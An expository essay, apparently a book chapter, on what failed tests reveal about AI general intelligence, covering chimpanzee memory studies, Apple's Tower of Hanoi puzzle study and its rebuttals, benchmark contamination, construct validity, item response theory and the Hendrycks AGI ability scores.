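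Other researchers soon noticed that the comparison was uneven. Each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials on the final task, after long training on easier versions, whereas each student had a single session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who then did substantially better than Ayumu had. Four people are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that people can't do the task.

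Practice may not be the whole explanation, however. Ai had as many sessions as her son and had worked with numerals since before he was born, yet she scored below the untrained students. *The Chimp Challenge*, by Roberts and Quillinan, also found that people still struggled with harder versions of the task. About 170 people played it as an online game. With five numerals, the best 66 came, on average, within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, although the online version was easier because the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps. With nine numerals, the best player succeeded in 18 percent of 174 attempts. The paper cites a report of chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight, and concludes that chimpanzees are still ahead.

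People do much better than chimpanzees on other measures of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviewed the experiments and estimated that a chimpanzee can hold about two items, compared with the traditional figure of about seven for adult humans. It put chimpanzees on a level with children of four or five. *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, from SEED Lab at St Andrews, reports a somewhat better result, with chimpanzees doing about as well as seven-year-olds on a task that needed little training. Collins's blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0* adds that Read and colleagues doubt whether the numeral task Ayumu performed measures working memory at all.

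People may simply have needed practice, or chimpanzees may really be better at this one task. Which explanation is right makes no difference to the premise. People counted as generally intelligent before the studies of practice, and they still would if the chimpanzees' advantage with eight numerals turned out to be real, because one narrow weakness hardly matters when they do so many other things well.

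A critic could object that we already knew people were generally intelligent, whereas with GPT-4 that is the point in dispute. A failure should indeed count for more when we know less about a system, and in 2023 the other evidence about GPT-4 was mixed. But a critic who argues this way is treating the failure as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, and has given up the claim that a general intelligence must pass.

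### People who cannot pass ordinary tests

Some people fail tests that most others pass easily. A blind person can't solve coloured grid puzzles on a screen. Someone with severe dyslexia may fail a timed reading test that an average twelve-year-old would pass, and an adult who never went to school may be unable to do written division. None of them lacks general intelligence, so general intelligence doesn't require passing every test that ordinary people pass.

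Defenders of the condition would say that a blind person, a dyslexic reader and an unschooled adult would pass under suitable conditions, which is usually true. The blind person needs the same puzzle in raised shapes, and the dyslexic reader needs more time or someone to read the questions aloud. The unschooled adult needs lessons, because changing the format won't help someone who has never learned to divide. If we excuse all three, we have to excuse a model for similar reasons. GPT-4V's trouble with reading grids from pictures resembles the blind person's difficulty, at least in part. If a model fails because nothing in its training covered the task, we should ask whether it could learn the task.

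Not every failure can be blamed on the test. If someone had the puzzle in raised shapes, plenty of time, clear instructions and weeks of teaching, and still couldn't find a single rule, we would begin to doubt that the test was the obstacle.

### Three versions of the premise

The premise that a general intelligence would pass the tests people pass can mean at least three things:

1. A general intelligence passes every test that ordinary people pass.
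2. A general intelligence passes most of the tests in a broad sample of those that people pass.
3. A general intelligence can learn to pass any test that people pass, at about the cost a person would need.

A critic who concludes that GPT-4 is not general because it fails one arbitrary test must assume that a general intelligence would pass every test. That assumption is much too strong. Any two minds with different bodies, senses or histories will find different things easy, so someone who can search every possible task will find one that people can do and the other mind can't, however capable it is. French's being with eyes on its knees would fail some test, and so would an intelligent alien that couldn't see colour. People would also fail some tests if the alien chose them. Requiring a mind to pass every test therefore makes generality depend on being very like us.

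If a general intelligence must pass every test, it must also be almost perfectly reliable. If a system has a 99 percent chance of passing each test and its failures are independent, its chance of passing 500 tests in a row is 0.99^500, which is less than 1 percent, and hardly any person would pass them all either.

The broad-sample version avoids both problems, and it is close to what Morris and colleagues have in mind when they set their pass mark for AGI a little below 100 percent. But it requires specifying which tasks the sample is drawn from and how they are chosen. Suppose a system can do 900 of a thousand tasks that people can do. A critic could pick twenty of the 100 tasks it can't do and report a score of zero, while the company that sells the system could pick twenty of the 900 it can do and report a perfect score. Twenty tasks chosen at random would give a score of about eighteen,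 and only that score is much evidence of how general the system is.

Tests are seldom random samples of tasks. Mialon and colleagues looked for questions that were simple for people and hard for machines, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how common they are. There is also no natural way to count tasks. Arithmetic could count as one task or as fifty, with long division among them, and the choice affects the total. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by giving ten abilities equal weight, which at least lets readers see the decision and disagree with it. On this version of the premise, GPT-4's failures in 2023 were evidence against its generality, but two tests were too few to show that it would have failed most of a fair sample.

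The learning version fits the human cases better. The students who did badly at the numeral task could improve with practice, and the adult who never went to school could learn division. It also stays close to the idea of general intelligence as the ability to do or learn many things. But it must limit the amount of training, because even a slow learner can get a long way by repetition. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals from 1 to 19 in order. One of them, Pal, eventually did this with perfect accuracy, but came to the laboratory on 498 days during the study. An adult learning nineteen unfamiliar symbols would probably need hours or days.

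It is hard to define how much experience a machine has used to learn a new skill. A person brings decades of experience to a new game, while a language model has already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Counting only the practice on the new game ignores that difference, but there is no agreed way to count the earlier experience. We also have to decide who did the learning. If engineers collect thousands of examples and retrain a model until it passes, Chollet would credit much of the resulting skill to the engineers. It is clearest that the model did the learning when it improves during the test, from the same instructions and feedback a person would get.

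Testing this version takes more work than critics usually put in. A single failed attempt shows little about what a system could learn, so a tester has to give it about as much practice as people need and then check whether it has improved. The word "any" also makes the claim too strong. A blind person cannot learn to sort objects by colour. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming new long-term memories may be unable to learn a card game over several weeks, yet may still hold a conversation and solve an unfamiliar problem on the spot. Most of us would hesitate to say that such a person had lost general intelligence altogether. A defensible version would be that a general intelligence can learn most of what people can learn, when it is taught in a form it can perceive.

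### Abilities that generality requires

The premise is most defensible if some tests matter more than others. Some abilities may be part of what we mean by generality. The definition used here includes unfamiliar tasks, so a system that could do ten thousand familiar tasks but no unfamiliar ones would not be a general intelligence. This requirement isn't a prejudice in favour of people, because it doesn't specify how a system must do the tasks. Similarly, bats, jets and seagulls fly in very different ways, but all of them have to stay off the ground to be flying.

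French himself leaves room for tests that a general intelligence should pass. He thought the best way to discuss general intelligence might be through the ability to sort things into categories, see analogies, learn new concepts and adapt old ones to a new environment. None of these requires a human body or childhood. If a test measures one of them well, and a system fails it badly under fair conditions, the failure does count against the system's generality. Chollet has made roughly this claim about failing the first of his ARC tests.

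The argument then depends on the word "well". A test of analogies has to use particular analogies, and people will naturally write ones that seem obvious to people. French thought this was unavoidable in a Turing test, where the questions that probe such abilities also expose a machine with different associations. Grid puzzles have less of this problem because they rely on shapes and hardly at all on culture. They don't avoid it entirely, since Gemini found a rule that fitted every example in a puzzle but wasn't the one the puzzle's author had intended.

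Critics also have to keep the list of required abilities short. It should include coping with novelty and probably some capacity to learn. Each further item makes the list look more like a description of a typical person. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, including visual and auditory processing, so a blind or deaf person could not reach the 100 percent they require of an AGI. That requirement may be acceptable if an AGI is defined as a machine that matches a well-educated adult in everything, but it would be strange for general intelligence as such. Chen and his co-authors make a related objection in their *Nature* commentary to judging machines by whether they think as people do.

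Failing even a good test of an essential ability may show only that a system has less of that ability than people do. French complained that the Turing test can only be passed or failed, although intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders to sparrows to dogs to people. GPT-4 solved some of the easy grid puzzles. If those puzzles were new to it, it could cope with some novelty, though much less reliably than people. A critic could fairly say in 2023 that GPT-4 was much less general than a person. A critic who said it wasn't general at all would have needed to set a minimum level of the ability and justify setting it above what GPT-4 could do.

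## Failures that come from the test and not from the model

The case against GPT-4 also depends on the test being fair. A test is unfair when a system fails it for a reason other than lacking the ability in question. Researchers call such a result a false negative, a medical term for a test result that misses a disease the patient has.

### Ability and performance

People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of that knowledge. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it ungrammatically still knows the grammar.

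The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*. A person and a machine can be equal in the ability being tested but score differently because they take in the task or respond to it differently. Firestone recommended putting similar limits on both, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. The first comparison between Ayumu the chimpanzee and the university students had roughly this flaw, because only the chimpanzee had practised.

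Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented at length with OpenAI's GPT-3, pointed out in 2020 that a bad answer doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge the answer requires, because the prompt may have failed to bring it out. A good answer does show that the model has at least some of that knowledge. Researchers call bringing it out elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts that a model gets. Branwen's point holds best for a single attempt. If many people try many prompts over several months and the model still fails, it probably can't do the task.

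### How a capable model can fail

Software cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and a language model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. The word "strawberry" can arrive as one token or as two or three. In 2024 people often caught chatbots saying that the word contained two r's instead of three. To get the right answer, a model has to recall the spelling of each token, whereas a person can look at the letters. The mistake is therefore poor evidence that a model can't count to three. A tester can check whether tokens are the problem by typing the word with spaces between the letters, because each letter then usually gets its own token.

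Presenting a test as pictures causes similar problems. Since o3 did much better on the ConceptARC puzzles as text, most of its failures on the pictures must have come from misreading the grids, and they are weak evidence about its abstract reasoning.

A model can also fail a test because it reaches the limit developers set on how many tokens it may write in one answer. Some puzzles in a 2025 Apple study, discussed below, had solutions too long for the models to write within that limit.

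Sometimes the marking is wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and each project's own tests then check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the audit behind this decision. OpenAI's staff examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent), including tests that rejected working programs.

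The auditors picked problems that a model often failed, so flaws are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole. But arguments from a model's failures rely on exactly those problems. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that AGI is mathematically impossible, cite the audit as a reason to distrust high scores. The audit is at least as good a reason to distrust low scores, since a test that rejects working programs makes a model look worse than it is.

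A poor prompt can hide an ability too. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked models to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, and accuracy fell as the numbers grew. They then told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, multiply the polynomials and turn the result back into a number. The number 7,869, for example, became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. The powers of x mark each digit's place, which makes the digits harder to mix up. With this prompt, Flash did better than before, and better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. A tester who tried only the ordinary prompt would have underrated Flash. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate that the harness can make as much difference as the prompt.

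### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), the best-known recent claim that a failed test had exposed a basic limit of language models. The team tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Because the models might have seen the usual mathematics benchmarks in training, the team used four puzzles that it could make harder one step at a time. A program checked every move.

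The Tower of Hanoi was the most disputed puzzle. It has three pegs and N discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to the third peg one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on top of a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player must move the N − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, and afterwards must move them all back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves, M(N), is therefore 2M(N − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of discs, but each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution.

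Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time. The accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to about zero with more. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of discs even when Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out.

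In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude made only about four valid moves before making an invalid one, and it failed even with three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings to solve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop reasoning skills that carry over to harder problems, and that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers.

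Gary Marcus discussed the study in The Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can move three or four wooden discs, but few adults could write out 255 moves without a mistake or any discs to look at. The study compared models only with one another, so it had no human baseline.

### The objections and what survived them

The most widely discussed reply came out the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

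- Some answers were too long to write. A move takes about ten tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Claude and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, could write at most 64,000.
- Some river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the models scored zero for failing to get them across.
- The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in another form. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give firm figures.

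Apple's team accepted part of this criticism, and their revised paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and river crossings with six or more pairs. But lack of room for the answer can't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight discs. A solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Running out of room would also leave the list of moves unfinished, whereas the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 of 255.

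Lawsen concedes in a corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. His first draft had put the limit at six or seven discs because it assumed that the models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step. Readers told him that the models didn't do this. He then suggested that the models had stopped early by choice, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some unfinished lists but not wrong moves.

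Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, then began a new request from the position it had reached, so that it never had to write a long answer. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled with four or more discs and often moved the same discs back and forth without making progress.

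The river crossings turned out differently. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only versions that have a solution, and Gemini solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back for the next, so that no actor is ever without their own agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which calls for more careful planning, but it did well with two or three pairs and a boat for two. Apple's finding about small river crossings was therefore true of the models Apple tested, but not of every reasoning model of the time.

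### Slips or failures of reasoning

The objections did not refute the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but people still disagree about its cause. One possibility is that a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets each token right 99.99 percent of the time would write 10,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results well, however. At such a rate, a model that solved the five-disc puzzle (31 moves) 98 percent of the time would solve the eight-disc puzzle (255 moves) about 85 percent of the time, since 0.98^(255/31) ≈ 0.85. DeepSeek-R1 solved it only 18 percent of the time.

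Raju and Netrapalli propose that errors build up as the answer gets longer. At each step, a model has to pick out the few relevant tokens from everything written so far, and it does so with a slight error. In their account, this error grows with the length of the text, and the model makes a wrong move once the error passes a threshold. In one simple case, their formula gives an accuracy of 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the number of moves and r measures how noisy the model is. If only the length changed, a model that solved problems of 31 moves 98 percent of the time would solve problems of 255 moves about 6 percent of the time, which would look like a sudden collapse.

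To test the idea, they gave three models a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi and asked for the first c moves. They shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a simple rule for which disc to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and it followed their curve closely. They concluded that accumulated small errors caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning.

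A good fit is some evidence for this explanation, but other explanations might predict a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, though it worked when the prompt forced the model to use a particular method. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

Shojaee and colleagues had also found that giving the models the method doesn't prevent the collapse, but they took this as evidence that the models can't follow logical steps reliably. The two groups largely agree about what the models do, but disagree about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without slips. We wouldn't usually say that someone who slips on the fortieth line of a long calculation can't reason. But we do expect people to notice some of their mistakes and go back, and the models in Apple's study often stuck to an early wrong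 answer until they ran out of tokens. Whether or not it counts as a failure of reasoning, that is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to handle long tasks on its own.

Newer models still have trouble with long chains of exact steps when they work without tools, but they can often solve such problems if they are allowed to write and run a program. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that leading models without tools were 1 percent accurate on circuit problems that take many steps. With a tool for running code, they got 44 out of 50 right.

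### What a defender has to show

The claim that a better prompt or format would have prevented a failure is convincing when someone removes the suspected obstacle, changes nothing else, and the model succeeds. Without that evidence, the same claim could be made about any failure, even a pocket calculator's failure to write a poem.

Some of the excuses above meet this standard. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" but counts them correctly when spaces separate them, the tokens caused the mistake. The impossible river crossings don't need an experiment, because nobody could have solved them. But the output limit doesn't excuse the failures with eight discs, since Gemini still failed when it had to write only a few moves at a time.

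Lawsen's test with the short program is harder to interpret because it both shortened the answer and replaced the task with a standard programming exercise, whose solution the models had probably seen many times in training. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point about letting models use tools, comparing it to a student in an exam on integrating by hand who complains that software could give the answer instantly. The comparison is fair if the test is meant to measure work without help, but less fair if it is meant to measure generality, because people who have to do a long calculation at work are free to use a computer.

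Better-designed tests can separate the possible causes of a failure. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long chains of reasoning, puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt and asks for each move and the resulting position. A tester can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the discs.

A defender also has to avoid giving help that supplies the missing ability. Telling a model the rule behind a grid puzzle would raise its score, but the test is meant to measure whether the model can find the rule. If someone tries a hundred prompts and reports the one that worked, it may have worked by luck, so they should try it again on new questions. Until a defender can show the model succeeding under fair conditions, blaming the test is only a guess, though it may be a reasonable one if the tester skipped an obvious check.

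### Passes that mislead

Passing a test can mislead as well. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that we can't infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. Even if any general intelligence would pass a certain test, concluding that a system is a general intelligence because it passes would be the mistake of affirming the consequent. It would be like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed the street.

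His best example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing corners were the same colour, so the dominoes can't fit. Both give the right answer, but only the person's method immediately settles the question for larger boards. A tester who saw only the answers couldn't tell the two methods apart.

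Contamination is a common reason for a misleading pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. If a faulty test rejected other working programs, a model that had memorised the reference solution could still pass, while a model that worked out its own solution might fail. Landgrebe and Smith describe another study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

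A comparison with people can also reveal contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, whereas people did better on the 2025 one. The newer questions may therefore have been easier, and the models may have done better on the older ones because they had seen them in training.

Models also pass some tests by using shortcuts. Mitchell told Eisenstein that a machine can pick up statistical patterns in language too subtle for people to notice, and use them to reach the right answer without understanding the question. The marking can reward shortcuts too. Landgrebe and Smith report that when one language model marks another's answers, it tends to favour longer ones and can give credit for citations and neat formatting even if the content is no better.

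Sometimes people build much of the solution into the system. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extra training in reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the position after it. The system sent the model each request several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more often wrong.

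The voting makes the system far more reliable. If each answer is right with probability p and the system accepts a move once it leads by k votes, the accepted move is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), assuming that errors are independent and there is only one likely wrong answer. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake rises from practically zero without voting to about 99.9 percent with a required lead of three votes.

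This result supports the view that models fail at long puzzles because slips accumulate, since the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. But it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could have solved the puzzle by itself, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves and designed the voting. They say they were testing whether models can carry out clear instructions, and that insight into how to solve a task is a separate ability.

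Roitblat goes much further, arguing that people solve nearly all of the problem whenever a language model succeeds, because they choose its design, training data and prompts and leave it only simple adjustments to make. That seems too strong. Parents and teachers also supply much of what a child needs to do long division, but the child still does the division. His criticism works better against particular studies. He notes that in one comparison with doctors, researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model that worked alone, while doctors using a model wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. The researchers could have run the model again with the doctors' prompts to find out how much the model itself contributed.

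## What a failed test measures and how strong it is as evidence

Even when nothing interferes with a model's performance, a test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Reasoning and intelligence can't be observed directly, so psychologists infer them from how people do on particular tasks and call such qualities constructs. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its designers say it measures.

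### Kinds of evidence for validity

A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. A set of grid puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning would lack content validity if every puzzle were about symmetry. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a less obvious example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers.

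The puzzles have convergent validity if people or models that do well on them also do well on other tests of abstract reasoning, such as verbal analogies. They have discriminant validity if their scores don't closely follow scores on tests of something else. If puzzle scores correlated more strongly with eyesight than with scores on verbal analogies, we would suspect that the puzzles measured eyesight rather than abstract reasoning. They have criterion validity if their scores agree with an outside standard, such as how well someone later does a job that requires abstract reasoning.

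Criterion validity is hard to establish for tests of machine intelligence because people disagree about the right standard. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on Chollet's puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models with higher puzzle scores didn't reliably have higher ratings. They take this as a reason to distrust intelligence tests. But people may vote for an answer because it is friendly or neatly laid out, so the mismatch could equally be a reason to distrust the ratings as a measure of reasoning.

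### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often builders of language model benchmarks address these questions. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and used a language model to screen out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers picked 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

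About 78 percent of the papers defined what their tests were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent gave any evidence of construct validity, 32 percent compared their results with a human baseline, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. About 12 percent took all their questions from easily available data, and another 27 percent took some of them that way. Random sampling of any kind was used in 17 percent.

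These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school math word problems, as an example. Its designers presented it as a way to test informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the story and do the arithmetic, so a model that gets a problem wrong may have reasoned correctly and multiplied incorrectly. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 22 + 6 × 9, which the marking program would calculate. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school math, but that its connection to logical reasoning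 more broadly needs a clearer explanation.

The review also recommends reading the wrong answers and sorting them by cause. If most of them come from a lack of the ability in question, the test is probably measuring that ability. This seems the most useful check for anyone drawing a conclusion from a failure, because a particular model can fail a generally valid test for an unrelated reason.

### Tests that every model fails

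A valid test still measures very little if it is much too hard. Item response theory, which exam designers use to calibrate questions, makes this precise. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. A third number, a, measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as ability passes the difficulty of the question. The chance of a right answer is

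P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

and the information the question provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). Information is highest when the test-taker has an even chance of success, and close to zero when success or failure is almost certain. For a question with a = 1.5 and b = 3, the formulas give:

| Ability θ | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.024 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.10 |
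| 2 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 98.9% | 0.024 |

A model at θ = 0 passes about one question in a hundred, and each question provides about a twentieth as much information about it as about a model at θ = 3. The last row shows a saturated test, which is uninformative because the model passes almost every question.

Suppose a model gets none of a hundred such questions right. A model at θ = 0 would do that about 33 percent of the time and a much weaker one at θ = −1 about 78 percent of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes between them. A model at θ = 1 would do it less than 1 percent of the time. A score of zero therefore puts an upper limit on the model's ability, but doesn't show how far below that limit the model is.

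The hardest level of GAIA, the set of research questions from 2023, was too difficult to show whether plugins helped GPT-4, which scored zero with and without them. On the easiest level, GPT-4 scored 30 percent with plugins and less than 10 percent without.

Item response theory usually assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone who answers it. This is often a reasonable approximation for people of similar background, but much less so when comparing people with language models, because different questions are hard for each.

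### When a human test measures something else in a machine

Psychologists check whether a test is valid for people by studying how people's scores differ. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, the solver sees a pattern of shapes with one piece missing and chooses the piece that completes it. Nearly everyone who takes the test can see the shapes, so differences in their scores come mostly from reasoning.

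The same test may measure a machine's visual perception. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that models do worse than most people when given the problems as images. When given the problems in words, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The paper also describes an engineer who enlarged some of Chollet's grid puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception, not reasoning.

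The enlarged puzzles are fairly good evidence for this, although a bigger grid also makes the input longer, which can itself cause mistakes. The descriptions are weaker evidence, because whoever describes a pattern has already decided which features to mention, which is part of what a person taking the test has to do.

A test can also overstate a language model's ability. Psychologists often measure working memory by reading out a list of digits and asking a person to repeat it. The person can't look back at the list, but a language model usually has it in its input, so the test mostly measures the model's ability to find and copy text.

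One test can also reveal less about a machine than about a person, because a person who is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. GPT-5, by contrast, was excellent at mathematics but could not store new long-term memories.

### Ten abilities instead of one test

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult and does not rely on any single test. Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. The theory has three levels, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

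The paper specifies tasks with examples and doesn't tie the score to one fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, which makes contamination and saturation less of a problem. The drawback is that two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 as follows, with ten points for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
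|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, which the scored version of GPT-4 lacked. Reasoning contributed seven points. GPT-4's zero for reasoning probably means that it fell short of the level the tests required. The zero can hardly mean that GPT-4 had no reasoning ability, because it solved a third of the easy grid puzzles in 2023.

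In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would do better in a suitable harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would get full marks on every ability. Khoja, a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, estimated in 2025 that there was a 50 percent chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

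The total score depends on which abilities are included and how much weight each gets. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses the 2025 scores but notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose their own list of ten. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of human abilities as Hendrycks and colleagues but gives half the weight to senses and movement, so a system that reasoned perfectly but couldn't sense or move would score at most 50 percent. Todd suspects that even a perfect score on the ten abilities wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. This concern about content validity would apply to any list.

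### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the warning into the total. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

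M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest scores matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 percent to 7, and GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24. (He uses 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

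These figures depend heavily on how the formula treats zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16 percent for GPT-5. Using one hundredth would have given about 39 percent. Nobody can tell whether a model has a millionth or a hundredth of a person's ability to store memories, so the exact result means little. Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which reached about 18 percent, but someone else could pick a benchmark on which GPT-5 did much better.

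An average can hide a serious weakness, and how much the weakness matters depends on whether the system can work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting a lot of text, such as all the code for a project, into the model's input. This can work for a task that takes an afternoon, but they argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

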